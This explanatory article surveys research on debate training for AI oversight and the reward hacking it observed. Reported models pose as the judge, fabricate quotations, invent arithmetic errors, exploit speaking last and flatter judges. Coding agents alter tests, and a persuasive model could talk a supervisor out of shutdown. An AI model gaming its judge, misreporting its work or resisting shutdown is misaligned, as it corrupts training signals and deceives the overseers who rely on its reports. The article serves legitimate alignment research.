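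## Debate as a training signal where there is no answer key

Rewarding models for their arguments over maths problems is simplest when a program can check the answers, but most work has no such program. For example, nobody can write one that tells a fair summary of a planning dispute from a slanted one, or a promising research plan from a dull one. Researchers call these fuzzy tasks, and reinforcement learning has improved models much less on them than on maths and code. The main reason, according to Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, is that developers can grade maths and code solutions at scale.

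Developers can replace the checking program with a model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model reads the work, and its verdict becomes the reward. The method works on any text that a model can read, but the model in training soon learns what fools the judge. Debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, would add a second model that earns its reward by finding errors in the work.

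### The DeepMind experiment

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a large test of this idea, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition maths problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They chose maths because its problems have answers, which let them measure what happened during training. Except in one comparison run, the training never used those answers.

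1. The proposer reasons in private and then writes out a solution for the others to read.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The proposer's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

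The judge, Flash Lite, stays frozen throughout training and solves 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was grading a model that was better at math than it was. Kenton and colleagues wanted this mismatch because they expect companies to use each generation of models to grade the next.

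For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random and generates the earlier turns once. It then samples several versions of the chosen turn and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. If, against the same solution, one critique wins three votes and another wins six, the difference must come from the critiques or from noise in the judge. After training, developers keep only the proposer's first answer.

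### What the 45% measures

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training on the judge's verdict alone and with RLVR, which uses the answer key.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

They treat the answer key as a ceiling and ask how much of the distance to it the critic made up:

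(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 0.45.

The share of the gap that debate recovered is a ratio of two small differences, so it changes a lot when either one does. The 77.3% ceiling comes from a single run, and its 95% interval reaches down to about 75.9%. Debate would have recovered 65% of the gap if the true ceiling were 75.9%, and 35% if it were about 78.7%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is really the higher one at 99.87%, but they say this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

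Most of the capability gain from training without an answer key came from the judge alone, which is ordinary RLAIF. If the model began at about 66%, training on the judge added six or seven points, the critic added two more, and the answer key would have added another two or three.

But the table makes the judge-only runs look better than they would in practice, because the researchers used the answers to find each run's peak. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked early and then fell as the model learned to please the judge, while the reward kept rising. On a fuzzy task, a developer sees only the reward and cannot tell when to stop. With the critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important in practice than the two extra points. It also matters more for capability, because a method that gets worse with too much training is hard to use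 on tasks where developers cannot measure when accuracy starts to fall.

### How the judge held up

To see whether the model was fooling the judge, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Writing TP for correct solutions accepted, TN for wrong ones rejected, FP for wrong ones accepted and FN for correct ones rejected,

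MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 solutions are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of the 70 correct solutions and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, so the correlation between acceptance and correctness is 0.61. Later the model has learned to sound convincing, and the judge accepts all 70 correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The average reward has risen from 0.72 to 0.97, although the solutions are no better, and the correlation has fallen to 0.27. The gap in average reward between correct and wrong solutions has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.1, so training now does little to favour correct maths.

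In the runs without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily. The proposer began inserting commentary in which it posed as the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge kept checking solutions step by step, and the coefficient stayed level for much longer. The proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not pose as the judge.

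Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve problems alone. The model fooled this judge quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. With a critique and a reply, training with the weak judge came close to the accuracy reached with the normal judge and a critique alone. The reply had added nothing with the normal judge.

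Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one made the model exploit the judge faster. Having the proposer write its work in short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the fall steeper. The second result fits poorly with the hope behind factored cognition, that a weak checker does better when the parts are small. The researchers guess that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

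They also found that what a model learns from a judge carries over to new problems better than what it learns from an answer key (RLVR). With RLVR, reward was much higher on training problems than on new ones, and the gap grew when they used only a fifth of the data, while with the judge it stayed small. One explanation is that a trick that fools the judge works on every problem, while the insight that solves a geometry problem helps with few others. If so, a few tasks on which the judge is easy to fool could spoil a much larger training set.

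### What debate training cost

Debate took more training steps to reach its best accuracy. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and because one model plays both, only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Separate models would double the memory needed. The researchers compared versions of the two players from slightly different points in the run and found that both improved at first, and that the whole system settled after about 40% of the steps. They do not know why it settled below the answer-key ceiling.

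The method also depends on the word limits. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that without a limit the critic learned to fool the judge and accuracy collapsed. Even with the limits, critics developed habits of emphasis that had little to do with mathematics. Kenton and colleagues think players in debate training will learn to fool the judge by default unless developers restrain them. However, a critic with 100 words may not have room to explain a subtle error, so the limit could also keep real flaws from the judge.

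In a separate test, they trained only the critic and used the answer key to set its reward, without showing it the answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth. It seems the critic could detect more than it managed to convey, either because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or because the judge was slow to change its decision.

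All of this concerns problems with one short answer. The judge decides whether that answer is right, and a critic's finding a flaw in the reasoning does not settle the question, because a flawed argument can still reach the right number. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. An essay or a research plan has no final number, so this difficulty would not arise, but researchers would also have no answer key to check the judge's decision against.

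### A smaller run in which the judge got worse

Lennie Wells, Joan Velja and two co-authors ran a similar experiment earlier in 2026 through MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety researchers. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, as proposer and critic on the harder problems of a standard maths benchmark, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. As in the DeepMind runs, the proposer's final accuracy was between the results of training on the judge alone and of RLVR. When they used Qwen3-30B as the judge, the methods performed about the same, because that judge could already tell nearly all the right answers from the wrong ones.

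Their evidence is weaker. They ran each setting with one random seed, worked harder on the debate prompts than on the judge-only baseline prompts, and limited the model to 768 tokens per turn. Kenton and colleagues think this limit was needed because the model had nearly mastered the problems before training began. One of these runs cost about $250, though, so people outside the large companies can repeat it.

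The judge's verdicts unexpectedly got much worse after about 50 steps, because the critic attacked every solution harshly and the judge began to reject correct ones. Yet the proposer kept improving. This is possible because training depends on the difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions, not on the overall level of reward. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks lower these rates to 45% and 5%. If 70% of solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 81% to 60%. But a correct solution's average reward is still 0.40 higher than a wrong one's, compared with 0.50 before.

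A judge that has become too strict can still train a proposer, but one that accepts everything cannot. This supports using debate to improve answers, and it means the judge's accuracy is a poor measure of whether training is working. It doesn't show that developers can rely on the critic's arguments for other purposes.

### Whether the critic needs training

How easily other companies could adopt debate training depends on whether the critic helps only when it trains alongside the proposer. If so, few companies could copy the technique from a blog post. But if an ordinary model with a good prompt works as well as a critic trained that way, anyone who already uses a model as judge can add a critic in an afternoon.

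Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, examined this without training anything. For each question, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, about 52,500 model calls per question. An open model scored every exchange. They then calculated what would happen if the proposer submitted the best-scoring of n solutions and the critic the most damaging of m critiques. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom among N, best-of-n selection picks it with probability

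(r/N)ⁿ − ((r−1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being picked when n is 1 and about an 18% chance when n is 10. Raising n or m therefore imitates training one player harder, and the researchers can vary the two separately. The method costs about $500 per question, and they tried it on 28 questions covering programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

Selecting by the judge's score alone sometimes favored worse solutions, which is reward hacking without any training. Adding a critic generally raised accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of random ones made no measurable difference. Letting the proposer reply improved results on programming and the visual puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs, where giving the model more room to think worked better.

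In the DeepMind experiments, preliminary runs with a fixed critic, an existing model that was not trained further, did no better than the judge alone, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic is essential. This conflicts less than it seems to with Arcadia Alignment's finding, which came from best-of-n selection. Best-of-n treats every question separately, so it cannot discover a trick that works on all questions, such as posing as the judge. Reinforcement learning can discover such tricks, and a fixed critic cannot learn to point them out. Arcadia Alignment lists this limitation and also notes that its questions may have been too easy, or its selection too mild, for a stronger critic to matter. To save money, its researchers turned off the debaters' private reasoning, which also handicapped the critics. Some raised false objections before finding a real one, which gave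 the judge reason to doubt them.

### When a critique improves a verdict

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested how well a weaker judge can tell whether a stronger model's answer to a programming or logic problem is correct. They measured the judge's macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct answers and on wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by always agreeing.

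For three of five model pairings, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with having the proposer defend its answer unopposed. It made no difference for the other two. The gains were in the judge's verdicts. The proposer's answers did not change, and nobody trained a model on the verdicts.

In the pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised the two sides instead of testing them. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge checked the answer for itself in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, and in 16% to 31% with one. The benefit came mostly from rejecting wrong answers, which is more useful for training because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model a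 bad habit, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (updated June 2026), Elasky and colleagues' online post about the same project, adds maths problems and compares four versions of what the judge reads.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Answer and one critique | Answer and its author's defence | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
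| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 89.6 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 76.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 84.6 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 75.2 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 70.9 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
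| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count gains in five of the eight rows when they compare full debate with the author's defence alone. But ordinary RLAIF shows the judge only the answer, and against that baseline the gpt-oss gain in maths disappears. In maths, a one-sided defence makes the judge worse than no argument at all, because it leads the judge to accept wrong answers. Compared with showing the answer alone, one critique clearly helps in four of the eight rows, all with the more capable pairings, and later rounds add almost nothing.

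A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours a judge that splits its verdicts evenly, which debate encourages. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting accuracy, which rose by about 11 points on both logic pairings and by 7.6 on code with the larger Qwen models, but by only 2.5 for the same models in maths. They also recalculated the gains using the difference between how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, which is the quantity that would affect a proposer in training. The gains remained.

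The same commenter pointed out that the critic in these experiments may agree with the proposer, which makes the setup a scaffolded grader rather than a contest. Elasky and colleagues accept that the setup is not adversarial and want to test both adversarial and non-adversarial games under training. They also found that the judge did far worse on questions the critic had got wrong. Those questions are probably harder, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the gain comes from the judge approving a better-informed model's answers without scrutiny. A developer could get that gain more cheaply by making the better model the judge, unless it uses a weaker judge because people trust that judge more.

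### A protocol that would not train

Debate theorists have in mind something much more structured than simple critique. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw nobody can locate. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability. The prover then chooses which subclaim to pursue, ideally the one the estimator is most wrong about. The two repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough to check.

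In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train this with small Llama models on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator learned to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. An estimator that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the truth is, and in a sample debate from a trained model, the guesses stayed near 0.5. Accuracy stayed around 60% throughout the run, with no upward trend.

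The prover hardly learned anything. A measure of how far it had moved from its starting point stayed nearly flat, and its average reward was negative or close to zero. Its subclaims were often barely related to the claim above them. In one example, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the second was not directly related to the first.

Guan and Hou write in their abstract that agents settle into strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses. Their results support a weaker claim, because the prover barely changed in training and so did not learn to exploit the estimator. They say they have not refuted the protocol, and they list small models and shallow debates among their limitations, though elsewhere they deny that scale alone explains the failure. Most runs used a 1-billion-parameter model, lasted at most 100 iterations and updated the prover every fifth iteration,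 so the prover had about 20 chances to improve. The 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 iterations.

Their failure shows that incentives that are good in theory are not enough to get learning started. This suggests that the most ambitious forms of debate have added nothing to capability so far. The gains come from the simplest form, in which a critic reads an answer once and a judge decides.

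### Accuracy as the measure of success

The headline result of the DeepMind experiment is accuracy, which Hendrycks and Mazeika class as a general capability. Kenton and colleagues measure success on a scale from training on a poor reward to training on a perfect one. Any improvement on that scale is, by construction, a step towards what ordinary capability training would achieve with an answer key.

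Debate adds nothing as a training signal in maths, because answer keys exist and training on them works better. The externality depends on tasks without answer keys, which the researchers say are their target. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe writing quality, subjective judgement and open-ended research as entirely fuzzy, and nearly every task as partly fuzzy. A program can test whether code runs but not whether the next engineer will be able to maintain it. People can't supply that judgement either, because a single attempt by an agent can now run to millions of tokens.

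A town council might use a model to summarise 400 pages of objections to a new road. A judge that can't take in all 400 pages will reward a summary that is clear and sounds balanced, so training on its verdicts will teach the model to write summaries with those qualities. A critic that has read everything can quote an objection about flooding on page 212 that the summary leaves out, and the judge can check that page. The model then learns to include the flooding objection, which makes it more useful to the council and more honest.

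Checking the source can't settle whether the summary gives the flooding enough space, and the critic can always claim that something deserved more room. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones when there is no objective truth to the dispute. Fuzzy tasks contain both checkable questions and questions of judgment like this one, and debate would probably improve the checkable parts first. No one has yet published a debate-training run on such a task. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest doing one with small models and using a much stronger model, kept out of the training, as a stand-in for the truth.

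One reply to the charge that this research builds capability is that wrong rewards make models unsafe as well as less able. For example, a coding agent may discover that it gets rewarded for altering the tests instead of fixing the code. If this happens often, it may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. MacDiarmid and colleagues observed in 2025 that reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment of this kind. Brown-Cohen and Kenton call preventing it the primary motivation for debate, ahead of training on tasks designed to teach honesty.

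When the judge rewards a wrong solution that poses as the judge's own verdict, the model gets no better at maths and learns that impersonation is rewarded. Removing that reward fixes both problems, so the same correction improves capability and safety. But the experiments measured only accuracy and the judge's reliability. The closest test of misalignment was a run in which Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction with or without a critic, presumably because wrong answers were rewarded less. The researchers call this a mild test and leave learned misbehaviour to later work.

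The reply also assumes that companies will train on fuzzy tasks with model judges whatever safety researchers do. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say this is their best guess about how AI development will go. If they are right, debate mostly improves rewards that companies would have used anyway. If companies have been holding back because training on such rewards eventually ruins the model, then a method whose accuracy stays at its peak removes that obstacle.

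### Critics and verifiers at the AI companies

In 2024, OpenAI published CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code to help the people who grade ChatGPT's answers. McAleese and colleagues reported that raters preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases where the bug had occurred naturally. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone. OpenAI said at the time that it was beginning to bring models like CriticGPT into its process for labelling training data. This is an unusually direct statement of uptake, but it expresses an intention and gives no measure of how much any released model improved.

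The second method, prover–verifier games, is closer to debate. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* describes a game with a strong GPT-4 model as prover and a much weaker one as verifier. The prover alternates between a helpful role, in which it tries to get correct solutions accepted, and a sneaky role, in which it tries to get wrong ones accepted. The verifier learns to tell them apart, and the prover learns to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues, who ran the study, trained the verifier on grade-school maths problems with known answers, so the method needs an answer key and doesn't on its own provide a reward for fuzzy tasks.

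These two papers do pass the test of influence, at least among alignment researchers. Jan Leike co-authored both, and he led the 2018 reward-modeling proposal, which raised the question of whether people could judge skilled debaters. Harri Edwards worked on the prover–verifier games and later on the DeepMind debate experiment.

Information about what OpenAI did next comes from press reports. In 2025 The Information published an article titled "Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon". Second-hand accounts of the reporting describe one model that checks and grades another's answers, looking things up in various sources, to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that are hard to verify, but the technical details are unclear from these accounts. Such a verifier could be based on the prover–verifier games, or it could simply be a judge model with good tools, which any company using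 RLAIF would want.

Interconnects, a newsletter about how companies train AI models, reported that the research topic its author heard most about was "rubrics". In this method, a judge model grades each answer against criteria written for that prompt, instead of a general model of what people like. The newsletter also cited a report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that OpenAI was scaling this up, so that claim is third-hand. Rubrics look much like factored cognition because they split one vague judgment into several narrow ones, though teachers have long marked essays that way too.

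DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its own version in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs. Proofs have no final number to check, and where a problem does have one, a correct answer is weak evidence that the argument holds. DeepSeek first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and grades it, and that grade is the main reward for the proof-writing model. That model is also rewarded for assessing its own work accurately, which gives it an incentive to find and fix gaps before submitting a proof.

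DeepSeek's researchers noticed that a verifier can give a bad proof the right grade while listing flaws that aren't there, so they added a second model to check whether the reported flaws are real. Kenton and colleagues had no such check on their critic and relied on word limits instead. DeepSeek reported gold-medal-level results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, using a great deal of computation for each problem.

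DeepSeek's method resembles debate in that one model searches another's work for mistakes. It differs in that the verifier is rewarded for accuracy, so it does not compete with the proof-writer and gains nothing by arguing against a correct proof. The resemblance is weak evidence that DeepSeek took the method from safety research, because a company that wants to train a model on proofs needs a way to check them, and it would discover that its verifier invents flaws even if nobody there had read about debate.

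## Whether debate training makes models more persuasive

Unlike DeepSeek's verifier, a critic in debate training is rewarded for swaying the judge, whether or not the resulting verdict is right. If the training works, the critic gets better at convincing its judge, and it could use the same skill to sell insurance, win votes for a candidate or talk a supervisor out of shutting it down. Nobody runs debate training to make models more persuasive, so a gain in persuasiveness would be a capability externality in the strictest sense, and a more worrying one than a two-point gain on maths problems.

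### What the 2018 proposal conceded

Irving and colleagues raised the objection under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" and admitted that training for maximum convincingness sounds a lot like training for deception. Their first attempts to address this made the scheme worse. One was to reward both debaters when both are honest, but nobody can define honesty well enough in advance to reward it, so the two could settle on lies that sound consistent with each other. Exposing a lie must be rewarded, so one debater must gain when the other loses. Irving and colleagues also noted that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach systems to fool whatever gives them their rewards.

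Irving and colleagues were hopeful partly because debaters in their 2018 game choose their own answers, so the rules never force anyone to lie. A defence lawyer, by contrast, has to argue for the client, guilty or not. Irving and colleagues also wanted statements to be short. They thought a strong enough system might manipulate a person through text alone, but doubted that one short sentence could do it, and over many sentences the opponent would have chances to expose the attempt.

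They were less sure how debate would affect prejudice. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, and strong debaters would probably learn to influence that bias. Debate would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

In the only experiment in "AI safety via debate", a classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When two agents competed to convince it of different digits by choosing which pixels it saw, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could not alter the pixels, and the method depends on this. If debaters can lie about the evidence itself, the judge has nothing reliable to check their claims against, just as nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

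### More persuasive debaters, better verdicts

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether verdicts get better or worse as debaters become more persuasive. The questions were about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, which only the debaters could read. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, for three rounds of at most 150 words each. A program checked every quotation against the story, and the judge was told to trust only quotations that passed.

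Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive without training them, mainly by best-of-N selection, in which a second model picked the most convincing of up to 16 drafts. The second model had not read the story, so it could only select for persuasiveness.

The experimenters compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time.

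| What the judge had to go on | Model as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story itself got 92.5%.

To see how persuasiveness affected these verdicts, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters and gave them Elo ratings, as chess federations do for players. A debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability

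1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Debaters did better when they had the correct answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall. In a hypothetical example, the truthful side leads by 100 Elo points, and the judge picks the right answer 64% of the time. If best-of-N selection adds 150 points to the truthful side and 50 to the other, the lead grows to 200 points and the judge is right 76% of the time, even though the other side has also become more persuasive.

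Khan and colleagues found that selecting consultants for persuasiveness lowered judge accuracy, the opposite of the result for debate, because the consultants' persuasiveness increased more when they were wrong than when they were right. For example, suppose a consultant argues for the right answer half the time, and convinces the judge 80% of the time when right and 40% when wrong. The judge's accuracy is (80 + 60)/2 = 70%. If selection raises those rates to 95% and 75%, accuracy drops to (95 + 25)/2 = 60%. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already defend correct answers well and wrong ones badly, so they have more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

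The same skill therefore helped a judge who heard both sides and misled a judge who heard only one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the debate result also relies on the quotation checker. Without it, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Ordinary training had also already pushed their models towards honesty, so the result may not hold for a model that intends to deceive.

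### Training on the judge's confidence

Selecting among drafts is a mild form of optimisation. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Samuel Arnesen and two colleagues at New York University went further and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to win debates about the same kind of story. An earlier attempt at Anthropic to train debaters had not made the judge noticeably more accurate.

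At each turn the model writes two speeches, y₀ and y₁, for the same side. The reward r of a speech is the confidence the judge is likely to have in that side when the debate ends. Training then moves the model towards preferring the first speech with probability

P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ(γ·r(y₀) − γ·r(y₁)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and γ is a constant, set to 7 for debate. If the first speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the second 50%, the target is σ(1.4) ≈ 0.80, so the model learns to favour the first by about four to one. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula. A debater defending the wrong answer gets exactly the same encouragement.

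Arnesen and colleagues found that debate training made a model more convincing. Its win rate in debates against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and it won 82.5% of its debates against the version it started from. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, became about 4 percentage points more accurate. When the researchers trained consultants the same way, the judge sided with the consultants about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

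They also tried two stronger versions of consultancy to find out where debate's advantage comes from.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side | 75% |
| Two debaters who can answer each other | 77% |

Judges seeing both cases together accounts for seven of the nine points between a lone consultant and a debate. Single-round debates, in which neither side could reply, produced verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates, so refutation, on which the 2018 proposal depends, hardly mattered here.

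The trained debaters quoted 96% more words in their speeches than the untrained ones. The consultants seemed to quote less as training went on, though the trend was noisy, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated quotes from their first. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to a new judge, an unmodified GPT-4o that had not been used in training. The debaters' win rates with this judge and the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants.

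Arnesen and colleagues interpret this result as a sign that the debaters had learned to argue well in general, while the consultants had learned the peculiarities of one judge. This is good for oversight, but arguing in a way that works on judges a model was not trained against would also be useful to a general persuader. They expect that larger models and more computation could produce much more persuasive models.

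### People change their minds, weaker models less reliably

Both of those experiments used models that are now outdated, and both hid a text from the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known science and technology, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The debaters had no hidden text or quotation checker. About half the judges started with a correct general idea of the subject and half with a mistaken one, and each person judged one debate.

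The share of people choosing the correct statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after, which is consistent with 38 and then 53 people out of 92. This is a real improvement, but it only took people from below chance to slightly above it, far short of the 88% that people reached with checked quotations. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. However, the p-value for that change was 1.0 in their own significance test, so it isn't evidence that the benefit carried over.

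Listeners were 51% accurate before hearing a lone consultant and 49% accurate after. The consultants may still have been persuasive, because half of them argued for the false statement, and accuracy would have been 50% even if they had convinced every listener.

When models served as judges, the results depended on the model. GPT-5.2 went from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. In most settings, debate did not help model judges nearly as much as it helped people. Carro and colleagues also had judges discuss cases in panels. On panels of similar models, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even if the judge who was right was more confident, but this pattern reversed on diverse panels.

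The mixed results fit Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps when it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. A judge that starts at 85% accuracy has less to gain from a critic. Still, the weaker result is the relevant one for training, because developers who train by debate need many thousands of verdicts and will get nearly all of them from models.

### Persuasion as a route to better reasoning

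In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained to persuade learn reasoning that carries over to new questions better than the reasoning learned by models trained to be correct. They attribute this to the debater's need to give reasons and anticipate objections when facing a sceptical judge, whereas a model rewarded for correct answers can simply state them.

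They left the models' weights alone and evolved the prompts.

1. They began with 35 prompts in seven families, among them rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception.
2. The prompts competed in debates about stories that the judge could not read.
3. In each family the worse half dropped out, and a model wrote new variants of the survivors.
4. This went on for 20 generations.

In one version, a prompt's rating rose when it won. In the other, prompts worked in pairs, and a pair's rating rose when the judge picked the correct answer. With everything else equal, the prompts selected for winning had gaps between training and test accuracy up to 13.94% smaller than those of the prompts selected for correct answers, and did at least as well on the test questions.

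The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Selection for winning never uses the correct answers, so it has fewer ways to overfit to them, and overfitting is easy with as few as three training questions. A smaller gap between training and test accuracy also helps a user little if test accuracy is the same. The experiment measures the judge's accuracy, so it does not show that any model reasons better when it answers alone.

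Reedi and colleagues found that higher-rated prompts led to more accurate verdicts, and Khan and colleagues had found a similar effect with better debaters. In Reedi and colleagues' example run, however, rationality led until the last two generations, when deception overtook it. Kenton and colleagues suggested that the judge's rewards carried over so well to new problems partly because of tricks that fool the judge. A small gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones can therefore come from either sound argument or good tricks, and only checking against the right answers can show which.

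The 2018 proposal assumes that lying is harder than telling the truth. If so, a model should argue better for what it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They counted an answer as a model's belief if the model kept giving it when they repeated and rephrased the question. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, won more often when defending their own answer.

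This supports the assumption, though the judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained on much the same text as the debaters and may simply have shared their opinions. A separate comparison gave evidence against the assumption. In it, GPT-5 rated the arguments that models made against their own answers as better, particularly in clarity and relevance.

The experiment also showed a problem with letting debaters choose their side. Before each debate, the researchers described the judge as someone whose views clashed with the model's. When the models could choose, they tended to defend the position that would suit the judge. Irving and colleagues had considered the freedom to choose an answer a protection against lying, but in this experiment it allowed the models to flatter the judge.

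### What critics learned in training

Reinforcement learning optimizes much harder than best-of-N selection or 20 generations of prompts. In DeepMind's 2026 experiment, critics learned to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but they also learned to quibble over the wording of a problem, such as whether its numbers had to be real or could be complex. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end they rarely did.

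In the default prompt, the researchers told the critic to be an honest broker who confirms correct solutions. In another prompt, they told it to find the strongest evidence against the proposer. Both critics ended up behaving the same way because they were rewarded only for votes against the proposer.

In the runs where the researchers weakened the judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the proposer's solution, claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and put its accusations in bold and capitals. Its valid criticisms usually identified copying mistakes. When the proposer had a turn to reply, it also used capitals and accusations. Kenton and colleagues concede that they had hoped for different behaviour, although the extra turn helped the training.

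Some critics were also instructed to mislead the judge. Training led proposers to stop following a similar instruction, but the critics kept claiming arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the weakened judge still believed these claims.

In the smaller run with a Llama judge, the critic also made spurious objections, complaining in strong language that a solution was incomplete or fell short of a full proof, whatever the solution contained. When it had two turns, it began by saying that the solution seemed correct, then declared it wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. This exploits the advantage of speaking last, which Carro and colleagues measured in 2025 in debates between models that had not been trained to debate, where judges favoured the second speaker.

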